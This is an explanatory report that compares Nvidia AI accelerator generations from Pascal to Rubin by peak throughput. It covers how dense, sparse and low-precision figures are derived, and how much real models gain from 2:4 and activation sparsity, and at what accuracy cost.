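# Comparing AI accelerator generations by dense, sparse and low-precision peak throughput

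## What a peak throughput figure counts

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the arithmetic for training and running neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia dominates the market, and AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design competing chips. Comparisons usually start with *peak throughput*, the theoretical maximum number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second in a stated number format.

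One chip can have several peak figures. Nvidia's H100, its main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 16-bit peaks of about 989 and 1,979 trillion operations per second. The lower is the *dense figure*, the peak when the chip carries out every multiplication. The higher is the *sparse figure*, which also counts multiplications the chip skips because an operand is zero. Nvidia's H100 product page lists 1,979 with an asterisk. An earlier datasheet from Nvidia (2024) has a footnote for the asterisk: "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity".

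On the product page, 989 is the sparse figure for TF32, a different format, whose dense figure is about 495. The page lists rates for the H100 from 34 trillion to 3,958 trillion operations per second, a factor of 116 on one chip (own calculation). The usual unit is the teraflops (TFLOPS), a trillion floating-point operations per second. A petaflops is 1,000 teraflops.

The table lists the Nvidia generations that matter for comparing AI chips. The release years up to 2025 come from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), and the shipping dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip sales. Rubin's year comes from the roadmap that Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024) showed at the Hot Chips conference in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*.

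| Architecture | Main data-center GPU | Release year | First shipments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pascal | P100 | 2016 | |
| Volta | V100 | 2017 | |
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 | June 2020 |
| Hopper | H100 | 2022 | by October 2022 |
| Blackwell | B200 | 2024 | late 2024 |
| Blackwell Ultra | B300 | 2025 | mid-2025 |
| Rubin | Rubin | 2026 (roadmap) | |

### Operations, and the units that perform them

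Nearly all the arithmetic in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication. To compute one output, a neural network layer multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight and adds up the products. A matrix multiplication does this for many inputs and outputs at once. Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns gives M × N outputs, each the sum of K products. Each product takes one multiplication and one addition, so the total is 2MNK operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by the Nvidia engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), uses this formula. Multiplying two square matrices of 4,096 rows takes 137 billion operations, which an H100 would finish in 0.14 milliseconds at its dense 16-bit peak (own calculation).

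The 2 in 2MNK is there because chip makers count a multiply-accumulate, which the hardware performs as one fused step, as two operations: a multiplication and an addition. Some tables list multiply-accumulates and others list operations, so the same number can describe different throughputs. For one processor block of the H100 with 16-bit inputs, Tirumala and Wong list 4,096 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle with sparsity, while Pedersen and colleagues list 4,096 operations per clock cycle without sparsity. The two figures are consistent because 4,096 operations are 2,048 multiply-accumulates, and sparsity doubles the count.

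A processor block (Nvidia's term is "streaming multiprocessor", or SM) has two kinds of arithmetic unit: CUDA cores, which work on individual numbers, and tensor cores, which work on small matrices. An H100 block has 128 CUDA cores, each of which performs one 32-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so together they perform 256 operations per cycle. A single tensor core instruction multiplies two tiles of numbers and adds the result to another tile. The four tensor cores in an H100 block together perform 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit inputs, 16 times as many as the CUDA cores perform in 32-bit arithmetic.

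Nvidia introduced tensor cores with the V100 in 2017. Each V100 tensor core performs 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle, enough to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (2018) gives the V100's peak as 125 teraflops on its tensor cores and 15.7 in single precision on its ordinary cores. Other vendors have equivalent units under other names.

For AI work, "peak" now nearly always means the peak throughput of the tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the rates of the two kinds of core cannot be added together, and they use the tensor-core figure wherever a chip has one. The P100 has no tensor cores, so a trend line that starts there includes the gain from introducing them. That gain applies to matrix multiplication but not to code that cannot use tensor cores.

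### Number formats in outline

A floating-point format (the "FP" in the names below) divides its bits among a sign, an exponent that sets the scale of the number and a mantissa that holds its digits. The H100 figures in the table come from Nvidia's product page. They are tensor-core peaks, except for FP32, which runs on the ordinary cores. The figures from the TF32 row down are half the sparse figures Nvidia prints.

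| Format | Bits | Description | H100 dense peak (trillion operations per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP64 | 64 | double precision, mostly for scientific computing | 67 |
| FP32 | 32 | single precision | 67 |
| TF32 | 19 | Nvidia's shortened FP32 for tensor cores | 495 |
| FP16 | 16 | half precision | 989 |
| BF16 | 16 | Google's format, with the range of FP32 and fewer digits | 989 |
| FP8 | 8 | two versions, one with more range and one with more digits | 1,979 |
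| INT8 | 8 | whole numbers | 1,979 |
| FP4 | 4 | new with Blackwell; NVFP4 is Nvidia's version | not supported |

The format named in a peak throughput figure is the format of the numbers being multiplied. Tensor cores often add the products in a wider format, typically FP32. On both the A100 and the H100, the FP16 peak is the same whether the products are summed in FP16 or FP32.

From TF32 down, each halving of the storage size doubles the peak. (TF32 values take up 32 bits in memory, although only 19 carry information.) Numbers stored in fewer bits need less circuitry to multiply and take up less space when moved to that circuitry. They are also less precise, which can reduce a model's accuracy. The doubling is Nvidia's usual design choice, but there are exceptions. On Blackwell, a 6-bit format runs only as fast as FP8. On the B300, FP4 runs about 3.1 times as fast as FP8, according to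 Del Sozzo and colleagues.

### The formula

Nvidia's peak figures are products of four numbers:

peak throughput = processor blocks × multiply-accumulates per block per clock cycle × 2 × clock rate

The H100 has 132 active blocks. Each performs 2,048 dense FP16 multiply-accumulates per cycle, and the tensor cores have a maximum rated clock of 1.83 billion cycles per second (1,830 MHz). Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations gives 132 × 2,048 × 2 × 1.83 billion = 989.4 trillion operations per second. The sparse figure uses 4,096 instead of 2,048. Lockwood explains in *peak FLOPS* that the chip does no more arithmetic in that case. When two of every four values are zero, it can skip half of the multiplications, but Nvidia still counts them.

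The same formula reproduces the 16-bit figures of earlier chips. An answer on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, works through three of the four rows here:

| GPU | Blocks | Dense FP16 multiply-accumulates per block per cycle | Clock (MHz) | Peak (teraflops) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 PCIe | 80 | 512 | 1,367 | 112 |
| A100 | 108 | 1,024 | 1,410 | 312 |
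| H100 PCIe | 114 | 2,048 | 1,620 | 756 |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 2,048 | 1,830 | 989 |

The person who started that thread expected about 410 teraflops for the H100 PCIe and could not see where 756 came from, because he had missed that Nvidia had doubled the work each block does per cycle. He also found that the H100's tensor cores have a lower maximum clock (1,620 MHz on that model) than its ordinary cores (1,755 MHz). Another user tried the formula on the RTX A6000, a workstation card of the A100's generation, and got 309.7 teraflops, but Nvidia's white paper lists 154.8. The per-cycle rate differs between chips of one generation, so it isn't safe to apply the flagship's rate to other chips in its generation.

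Of the four numbers, the clock leaves the most room for choice. Nvidia uses the boost clock, the highest rate at which it specifies the chip to run. Supercomputer operators also report a theoretical peak, and Lockwood describes how they have based it on other clocks. For the A100, whose boost clock is 1,410 MHz, Nvidia has used the 1,305 MHz that the chip sustains on a standard benchmark, and the supercomputer maker HPE/Cray used the base clock of 1,095 MHz. Using the base clock instead of the boost clock lowers the peak by 22% (own calculation) and makes the machine look more efficient, because its measured speed is closer to the stated peak.

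Clock speeds can also change between announcement and sale. Nvidia (2022) gave preliminary dense FP16 figures for the H100 of 1,000 teraflops for the SXM version and 800 for the PCIe version. The final figures are 989 and 756. Mixing preliminary and final figures can throw a comparison off by about 5%.

### What the figure leaves out

Peak throughput does not reflect memory speed. The H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so it must perform about 295 operations per byte fetched to reach 989 teraflops (own calculation). Many AI workloads perform far fewer. The chip may also run below its boost clock. The hardware site Chips and Cheese reported in *Nvidia's H100* that a PCIe card dropped to 1,395 MHz, apparently because it had hit its power limit. Software reduces throughput further, since programs pad matrices to convenient sizes and leave units idle while data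 moves between chips. Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs across a set of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, while 35–50% is considered healthy.

Under favorable conditions, chips do get close to their theoretical peak. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured the A100 at more than 95% of its peak. An RTX 4090, a gaming card, reached over 100% because the test card ran faster than its official boost clock. Theoretical peak is therefore the most operations a chip can perform at the clock rate its maker specifies.

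Analysts still use peak figures, mainly because the alternatives are worse for comparing chips over long periods. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) treats them as an upper bound and a standard basis for comparison, while putting typical use in AI training at 20–70% of peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues, whose data run from 2007 to 2025, note that no benchmark covers all the chips of those years. Measured utilization can also be miscounted. For one training job in Nvidia's fleet, software reported 54% of peak when hardware counters showed 26%, because it had overestimated how many operations the model needed. Anyone can recompute a peak figure from four numbers, but the figure only supports claims about what a chip could do, so doubling the peak between generations may not double the useful work.

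### Die, package and product variant

"One chip" can now mean either a *die*, which is a single piece of silicon, or a *package*, which is the unit that goes into a server and may hold several dies. The H100 has one GPU die of 814 mm², close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. For Blackwell, Nvidia put two dies of about that size in one package and joined them with a 10-terabyte-per-second link so that they work as one GPU. Tirumala and Wong give this GPU a headline figure of 20 petaflops in FP4. That is equivalent to 10 petaflops per die, 40 per GB200 "superchip" (two GPUs and a conventional processor) and 1,440 per rack of 72 GPUs.

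Nvidia has counted GPUs both by die and by package. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, but Epoch AI notes that he was counting dies, and the number of packages was 3 million. Del Sozzo and colleagues count a package with several dies as one GPU. That suits buyers, who have to buy whole packages, but it is less useful for judging how much the circuits have improved, because part of the gain from Hopper to Blackwell comes from using twice as much silicon.

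Variants of one product also differ. The H100 SXM module is rated at 989 dense FP16 teraflops, 31% more (own calculation) than the H100 PCIe card's 756, because the PCIe card has fewer active blocks and a slower clock. Blackwell's main variants are closer together. Epoch AI puts the rating per GPU in GB200 systems 10% above that of the standalone B200, which Nvidia sells in servers as the HGX B200. At that ratio, 20 petaflops for a GPU in a GB200 corresponds to about 18 for a standalone one. Both use the same silicon design, so the difference must come from the clock or the number of active blocks. It is probably the clock, because GB200 racks are liquid-cooled and can remove more heat.

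Comparisons between generations need to use one variant of each chip throughout. From here on, "H100" means the SXM module, "B200" the standalone GPU and "GB200" the higher-rated version. Figures are per package unless otherwise noted.

### Growth factors and doubling times

Suppose a quantity rises from one chip to a later one. The *growth factor* G is the later value divided by the earlier one, and T is the number of years between them. The *annual growth rate* g is the constant yearly rate that would produce the same rise:

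g = G^(1/T) − 1

The *doubling time* D is the number of years the quantity takes to double at that rate. Since log2(G) is the number of doublings in the period,

D = T / log2(G) = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Dense FP16 throughput rose from 312 teraflops on the A100 to 989 on the H100 SXM module, so G is 3.17, or 1.66 doublings. The first shipments were about 2.33 years apart, which gives a growth rate of 64% a year and a doubling time of 1.40 years (own calculation, like the others in this example). The doubling time is 1.83 years if the H100 PCIe is used with the same dates. It is 1.20 years if the SXM module is used with only the calendar years 2020 and 2022 as dates.

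Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, so researchers normally fit a curve to many. Del Sozzo and colleagues regress the logarithm of each quantity on the year of release. The slope β of that line replaces ln(1 + g), so the doubling time is D = ln 2 / β. They find that the dense FP16 throughput of each year's top Nvidia GPU grew 68.7% a year, doubling every 1.32 years.

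## 2:4 sparsity and the doubled figure

That growth rate is based on dense figures, but Nvidia's headline figures are usually sparse. Sparse figures date from the A100 of 2020, the first Nvidia GPU whose tensor cores can skip multiplications by zero. Few weights in a trained network are exactly zero, so a developer who wants the higher rate must first *prune* the network (set some of its weights to zero). The zeros must also follow a fixed pattern called *2:4 structured sparsity*, with at least two zeros in every four consecutive weights.

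*Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, by the Nvidia engineers Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), explains the pattern as a compromise between accuracy and speed. A developer who can put the zeros anywhere can remove most of a network's weights without hurting accuracy, but the remaining weights are scattered and slow to fetch from memory. Even a network that is 95% zeros can run slower than the original. Removing whole blocks of weights makes a network faster but less accurate. With 2:4, every group of four keeps the same number of weights, so the hardware can always locate the next one.

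### One row of eight weights

Suppose a layer computes one output from eight inputs, or *activations*. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| | Group 1 | | | | Group 2 | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position in group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weight | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Weight after pruning | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
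| Activation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Product after pruning | 2.4 | skipped | −0.6 | skipped | skipped | 2.8 | skipped | −1.0 |

The simplest pruning method removes the two weights closest to zero in each group. Software then stores the four remaining weights (0.8, −0.6, 0.7 and −0.5) and a 2-bit position for each (0, 2, 1 and 3). With 16-bit weights, the row shrinks by 44%, from 128 bits to 72. The tensor core uses the positions to select the matching activations (3, 1, 4 and 2), multiplies the four pairs and adds the products to get 3.6.

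The original row gives 4.4. Pruning caused the whole difference, since the hardware computes the pruned row exactly.

The full row takes 16 operations. The tensor core performs only eight on the pruned row and finishes in half the time, but the sparse figure includes all 16, so it is normally exactly twice the dense figure. It is the throughput that a chip without this feature would need to finish the same matrix multiplication in the same time. Mishra and colleagues list 312 dense and 624 sparse teraflops for the A100 in 16-bit formats, and Tirumala and Wong give a 2:1 ratio of sparse to dense throughput per clock cycle for every format on Hopper and Blackwell.

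Two is the maximum speedup from 2:4 sparsity. Only one of the two matrices can be sparse, and its groups of four must run along the dimension along which the hardware sums the products. Additional zeros don't increase the speedup, because the format stores two values even for a group with three zeros. The programmer also has to compress the matrix beforehand and call a separate instruction, as *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) describes.

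### Whether the hardware reaches the doubled rate

The best public test is on the GB10, the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer. Nvidia advertises the chip at 1 petaflop, a figure for NVFP4 with sparsity, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *1PFLOP*.

In another thread, *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, a user published a program that measures the chip's peak. The program keeps its data in registers, the small stores inside each processor block, and issues tensor core instructions back to back, so memory speed does not limit the result. It measured about 511 trillion dense operations per second and 1,014 to 1,022 trillion sparse ones, against specifications of 500 and 1,000. Other users ran it on machines from Asus, HP, Lenovo and Nvidia and got 486–504 dense and 973–1,008 sparse. Sparse throughput was 2.00 times dense throughput in every test, including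 one by a user who had slowed the chip to two-thirds of its maximum clock and got 390 dense and 780 sparse.

So the doubled rate exists, at least on this chip, but the program never runs a model, and real work falls well short of that rate. A dense FP4 matrix multiplication in Nvidia's own library peaked at around 375 trillion operations per second on the GB10, because the chip's memory supplies only 273 billion bytes per second. Generating text for one user takes far fewer operations per second. In the thread's example, a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token (a token is a word or part of one) and produces 120 tokens per second needs about 0.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.14% of the measured dense peak (own calculation). Doubling the peak would not help that user. By the thread's estimate, the chip would have to work on about 450 tokens at once before arithmetic became the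 bottleneck.

Data-center chips may not quite reach twice their dense throughput with 2:4 sparsity. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) cites microbenchmarks in which Hopper's sparse instruction ran at less than twice the dense rate.

### What layers and whole models gain

In Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, Qin also timed the linear layers, which multiply activations by learned weights. The tests ran on three Nvidia GPUs with pruned weights and 2,000 to 16,000 tokens at a time, enough to keep the tensor cores busy. Sparsity made the FP8 layers 1.33 to 1.65 times as fast, depending on the GPU. *D²Prune* (2026) reports a similar speedup of about 1.3 times for the linear layers of the older LLaMA-2-7B on an A100.

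The speedup from 2:4 sparsity depends heavily on matrix size. Mishra and colleagues got close to 2× on the A100 only with large matrices. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) reports a similar pattern on the B200, where large batches approached 2× and small ones sometimes ran slower than dense.

AMD's chips have sparse hardware too, but the gain in the one available test was close to zero. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) timed 43 matrix multiplications from a language model on the MI300A. When weights were compressed once and reused, the median speed-up was 1.06×, too small for the study to distinguish from no speed-up. When weights were compressed on every call, dense was faster in all 43 cases.

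Whole models gain less than their linear layers, because weight sparsity speeds up only those layers. Qin served Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Serving has two phases: *prefill*, when the model reads the prompt, and *decode*, when it writes the answer one token at a time. In FP8, the sparse model was 27% faster than the dense one in prefill and 16–18% faster in decode. In BF16, it was 2% slower in prefill because vLLM's sparse code for that format was poor. When Qin ran the same pruned FP8 weights through dense code, the gain disappeared.

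| What was timed | GPU | Format | Speed relative to dense | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor core instructions alone | GB10 | NVFP4 | 2.00 | forum thread |
| Linear layers | L40S | FP8 | 1.65 | Qin |
| Linear layers | H100 | FP8 | 1.42 | Qin |
| Linear layers | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | FP8 | 1.33 | Qin |
| Linear layers | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | NVFP4 | 1.40 | Qin |
| Whole model, prefill | H100 | FP8 | 1.27 | Qin |
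| Whole model, decode, 64 requests at once | H100 | FP8 | 1.16 | Qin |
| Whole model, prefill | H100 | BF16 | 0.98 | Qin |

The H100 results allow a rough estimate of how much prefill could gain from better software. If the linear layers sped up by 1.42× inside the full model as well, they must have taken about 71% of the dense model's prefill time. Even if sparse code doubled the speed of these layers, prefill on this model would then be only 1.55 times as fast, a 55% gain rather than the advertised 100% (own calculations).

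### What pruning costs in accuracy

Nvidia's original method for preserving accuracy, described by Mishra and colleagues, was to train the network normally, prune it to 2:4, and then repeat the whole training run with the zeros held in place. It worked well on the networks of the time. The image classifier ResNet-50 scored 76.1% dense and 76.2% sparse, and the language model BERT-Large scored 91.9 on a question-answering test both ways. Some small image networks lost one to four points until the engineers reordered the weights before pruning, which spreads the large weights more evenly across groups.

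Doubling the amount of training is hard to justify for a large language model, so researchers turned to one-shot methods, which prune a finished model in hours and adjust the remaining weights to compensate. SparseGPT, from 2023, is the best known. These methods have done poorly in recent tests on current models. Lee and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and left the attention layers alone. The average score over four benchmarks of mathematics, science, instruction following and coding fell from 71.7 to 60.3, and the coding score fell from 60.2 to 43.1. With Wanda, a simpler one-shot method, the average fell to 19.0.

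In the MI300A study, the crudest method, which just deletes the smallest weights, did even more damage. It raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.39 to 231.

Retraining repairs the damage, but it takes a lot of data. Qin compared several versions of Llama-3.1-8B in FP8 on perplexity and on 250 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The best sparse version was Sparse-Llama, a public model made by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and retraining it on 13 billion tokens.

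| Llama-3.1-8B in FP8 | Perplexity | GSM8K problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| Pruned in one shot | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| Pruned, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| Pruned, retrained on 13 billion tokens (Sparse-Llama) | 8.19 | 63.2% |

The two retrained models have nearly the same perplexity, but one solves twice as many problems as the other. Their retraining data differed in both content and amount, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer retraining. It still suggests that perplexity is a poor test of whether a pruned model has recovered, and papers on pruning often report little else.

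Lee and colleagues split each feed-forward weight matrix into a 2:4 part and a dense part, so that only a quarter of its weights are zero instead of half. Without retraining, Qwen3-32B averaged 70.8, close to the original 71.7. On B200 GPUs in FP8, models pruned this way generated text up to 1.2 times as fast as the dense originals. This is probably the most practical result so far, but the speedup is far below 2×.

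2:4 sparsity is harder to use in training than in inference (running a finished model). The retraining recipe speeds up only the finished model. Training also multiplies by the transposed weight matrix, which swaps rows and columns, so the zeros would have to fit the 2:4 pattern along both rows and columns. Mishra and colleagues left that problem to future work. Sparse-Llama's developers and Qin also retrained their models to speed up inference, so their results are not evidence that a large model can be trained at the sparse rate.

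### Sparsity compared with a smaller format

A developer who wants more speed can also keep all the weights and store them in fewer bits. On the H100, sparse 16-bit and dense FP8 have the same advertised peak. Qin measured both on linear layers. Sparse 16-bit ran at 0.74 times the speed of dense FP8, and pruning the weights caused about seven times as much error in the layers' output as using FP8 did.

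Pruning causes a larger error than rounding because it deletes half of the weights, and storing the rest more precisely does not recover them. Rounding changes every weight slightly, and each extra bit halves the rounding error. For normally distributed weights, the two smallest of every four account for 13.2% of the sum of squares, so deleting them gives a relative error of √0.132, or 36%.

Pruning to 2:4 sparsity also saves less than half the memory, because the positions of the remaining values must be stored. A 2:4 matrix with k-bit values takes k/2 + 1 bits per original weight. With 8-bit values that is 5 bits, so the fair comparison is with a dense 5-bit format, whose error on the same weights is 5.5%.

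In Qin's tests, moving to a smaller dense format worked better than using sparsity wherever the hardware supported one. Sparsity is useful when no smaller format is available, as with FP8 on Hopper and NVFP4 on Blackwell.

Nvidia's 20-petaflop headline figure for Blackwell assumes sparse FP4, which has the further drawback of giving developers less choice over which weights to delete than the ordinary 2:4 pattern does. The hardware divides each group of eight weights into four adjacent pairs and keeps two of the pairs. Qin found that one-shot pruning to this pattern raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 7.0 to 109, compared with 22 for the ordinary 2:4 pattern. After retraining on 1 billion tokens, the pruned model solved 13% of the GSM8K problems, against 46% for dense NVFP4. Converting a model already retrained for ordinary 2:4 to the paired pattern wrecks it.

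### Who uses it

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis has bluntly criticised sparse figures. In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) list the use of these figures as the first rule of "Jensen math", named after Nvidia's chief executive, and describe 2:4 sparsity as something "which no one uses".

The clearest case of 2:4 sparsity in production use comes from the vendor, Nvidia. It reported that the Chinese company Tencent had used the technique in offline search services and sped them up by 1.3 to 1.8 times. Tencent retrained its models, as the original recipe requires, and raised the share of zeros in stages.

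Nvidia itself supplied another counterexample in March 2024 in MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware. In the open division, where companies may alter the model, Nvidia entered a version of Llama 2 70B with 2:4 sparsity in all its attention and feed-forward blocks. Throughput on H100s was 33% higher than in Nvidia's entry with the standard model, and the sparse model met the benchmark's 99.9% accuracy target without retraining.

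That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the collapses that Qin and Lee and colleagues measured. The model was larger than theirs, and the benchmark may have been less sensitive to the damage than math or coding problems are. Only part of the 33% came from faster arithmetic. Pruning also made the model 37% smaller, so it fitted on one GPU instead of being split across several, and Nvidia noted that the sparse model produced shorter answers. A benchmark entry is also not evidence that customers use the feature.

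For language models, the evidence since 2025 mostly supports SemiAnalysis. The developers of vLLM removed its 2:4 support in early 2026. They also dropped it from LLM Compressor, their tool for shrinking models, and vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?* gives the reason as "lack of hardware support and user interest". The lack of user interest is plausible, since vLLM's developers see what people ask for, but the hardware reason is puzzling because every Nvidia data-center generation from the A100 to Blackwell has sparse tensor cores. Companies with their own serving software could still be using 2:4 sparsity without saying so, but there are very few public examples.

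### Where the ratio is no longer two

Until recently, halving the sparse figure gave the dense one. That doesn't work for Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 revision of Blackwell. The figures here come from Nvidia's article *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, and the ratios are this report's own calculations.

| | Dense (petaflops) | Sparse (petaflops) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwell, NVFP4 | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
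| Blackwell Ultra, NVFP4 | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |
| Blackwell, FP8 | 5 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Blackwell Ultra, FP8 | 5 | 10 | 2.00 |

Dense FP4 throughput rose by 50%, while sparse FP4 throughput did not change. Patel and colleagues attribute the dense gain to Nvidia replacing many of the double-precision units with FP4 and FP6 units. Nvidia's article does not explain why the sparse rate stayed the same. The most likely reason is that Nvidia widened only the dense path, since few customers would have noticed a faster sparse one.

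Sparse figures usually make a new chip look better than it is, but here they hide a real improvement. Both chips have the same sparse FP4 figure, 20 petaflops. Halving it to estimate Blackwell Ultra's dense throughput gives 10 petaflops, a third below the actual 15. Nvidia seems to have noticed this, because the article leads with the dense figure.

### When a sparse figure is fair to use

When two chips both have a 2:1 ratio of sparse to dense throughput, comparing them in the same format gives the same result with either figure, because the factor of two cancels. The 16-bit gain from the A100 to the H100, for example, is 3.17 times either way. Dense figures also work for comparisons with chips such as the V100, which has no sparse mode, and the B300, which has a different ratio in FP4.

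The main risk is mixing dense and sparse figures. The H100's sparse 16-bit figure is 6.3 times the A100's dense one (own calculation), which is twice the true gain. A data series that switches from dense to sparse figures partway through includes the same false doubling, which inflates its growth rate.

A sparse figure can also describe the speed a particular buyer will get, but only under narrow conditions. The buyer's model must be pruned to the exact pattern the chip requires and have kept its accuracy on demanding tasks. It should already run in the smallest practical format, and it must process enough tokens at once for arithmetic to be the bottleneck. Sparse-Llama in FP8 on an H100 meets all of these conditions in prefill, where the measured gain was 27%. Applied to the H100's dense FP8 peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, that gain gives the equivalent of about 2,500 trillion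 (own calculation), while the specification lists 3,958 trillion. For a buyer without such a model, the dense figure is the right one, and it should come from the vendor's table rather than from halving the sparse figure.

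## Nvidia Rubin's 50 petaflops and sparsity in activations

In the examples so far, the zeros were in the weights. Rubin, which followed Blackwell in 2026, can apply the 2:4 pattern to activations instead. The chip picks the values to drop while the model runs, so nobody has to prune or retrain the model. Nvidia's headline figure of 50 petaflops in NVFP4 depends on this feature, and the dense figure is 35 petaflops.

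Nvidia's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, gives these peaks per GPU:

| Format | Peak (petaflops) | Nvidia's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVFP4, "inference" | 50 | sparse |
| NVFP4, "training" | 35 | dense |
| FP8 and FP6 | 17.5 | dense |
| FP16 and BF16 | 4 | dense |
| TF32 | 2 | dense |

The words "inference" and "training" can be misleading, because Rubin's peak for inference without sparsity is 35 petaflops, the same as for training.

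### How the label changed

The 50-petaflop figure predates the sparse label. When Nvidia presented its roadmap in March 2025, Patel and colleagues described the figure as dense FP4 and more than triple the B300's, in an article that also mocked Nvidia for quoting sparse figures.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* compares Rubin with Blackwell Ultra without labeling every figure as dense or sparse. It lists Rubin at 50 petaflops in FP4 and about 16 in FP8, and gives these as 3.3 and 1.6 times Blackwell Ultra's figures. The first ratio is too high because it divides Rubin's sparse figure by a dense 15. The second is too low, apparently because it divides a dense figure by a sparse 10; dense FP8 throughput more than triples.

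Before Rubin's launch, SemiAnalysis lowered the dense figure to 33.3 petaflops (50 divided by 1.5) in an article on a planned companion chip. *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* (Nvidia, January 2026) listed 50 petaflops for inference and 35 for training, against 10 for both on Blackwell. A footnote labels the 50 "Transformer Engine compute", referring to Nvidia's hardware and software for managing low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia attributes the higher figure to "adaptive compression" but doesn't explain what the chip compresses.

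Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, took this to mean that the chip finds zeros already in the data and skips them. That would not reduce accuracy, and the speedup would depend on how many zeros a model produces. Current language models produce few. Older networks used an activation function, ReLU, that turns every negative value into zero. Language models now mostly use smoother functions that rarely give exact zeros, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains. Chu and colleagues also reported that many engineers were skeptical, and said the 50-petaflop figure might be pure marketing.

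Nvidia described the mechanism in July 2026 in *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture*. The mechanism does discard nonzero values. One version of the article gives the figure as "50 petaflops of sparse NVFP4", while another omits "sparse". The product page now labels the figure clearly.

### How the chip drops activations

Nvidia's example is *attention*, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. Attention consists of two matrix multiplications with a function called *softmax* between them. With sparsity on, Rubin handles it in four steps:

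1. The first multiplication compares the current token with each earlier one and gives a score for every pair. This step is dense.
2. As the chip loads the scores from a store near the tensor cores, it keeps two of every four and records their positions.
3. Softmax turns the surviving scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It has half as many scores to process.
4. The second multiplication uses the shares to average the data held for the earlier tokens. The shares are now 2:4 sparse, so this step can use the sparse path. Its output is an ordinary dense matrix, and the rest of the model needs no changes.

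Dropping low scores can have little effect on the result because softmax is exponential. A score 3 points below another gets a share only 5% as large. The table shows one token attending to eight earlier ones, using invented scores and assuming the chip keeps the two highest in each group.

| | Group 1 | | | | Group 2 | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
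| Share, dense | 62.4% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 22.9% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Share, sparse | 64.4% | 0 | 0 | 23.7% | 3.2% | 0 | 0 | 8.7% |

The four dropped scores held only 3.1% of the total, but the loss depends on the order of the scores. If the same scores come as 5, 4, 3, 2 and then 1, 1, 0, 0, the chip has to drop the 3 and the 2 while keeping both 1s, and the loss rises to 12.4% (own calculation). Relevant words often stand next to each other, so this case is probably not rare.

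Activation sparsity still has an advantage over weight pruning, because the chip determines which activations to drop for each input, while a pruned weight is removed for all inputs.

### Which parts of a model qualify

Nvidia's July article covers only attention. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) adds that the feature also works on activations in the feed-forward layers. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Nvidia extended the claim to nearly all the linear layers, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia also said there that most models need no changes or fine-tuning, and that users turn the feature on with a flag. A flag makes sense if the feature can change a model's output, since skipping only exact zeros would hardly need one.

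How much of a model's work qualifies determines how close it can get to 50 petaflops. Suppose a share s of the matrix operations runs at 50 petaflops and the rest at 35. Then

effective rate = 1 / (s/50 + (1 − s)/35) = 35 / (1 − 0.3s)

At s = 30%, the effective rate is 38.5 petaflops, 10% above the dense figure.

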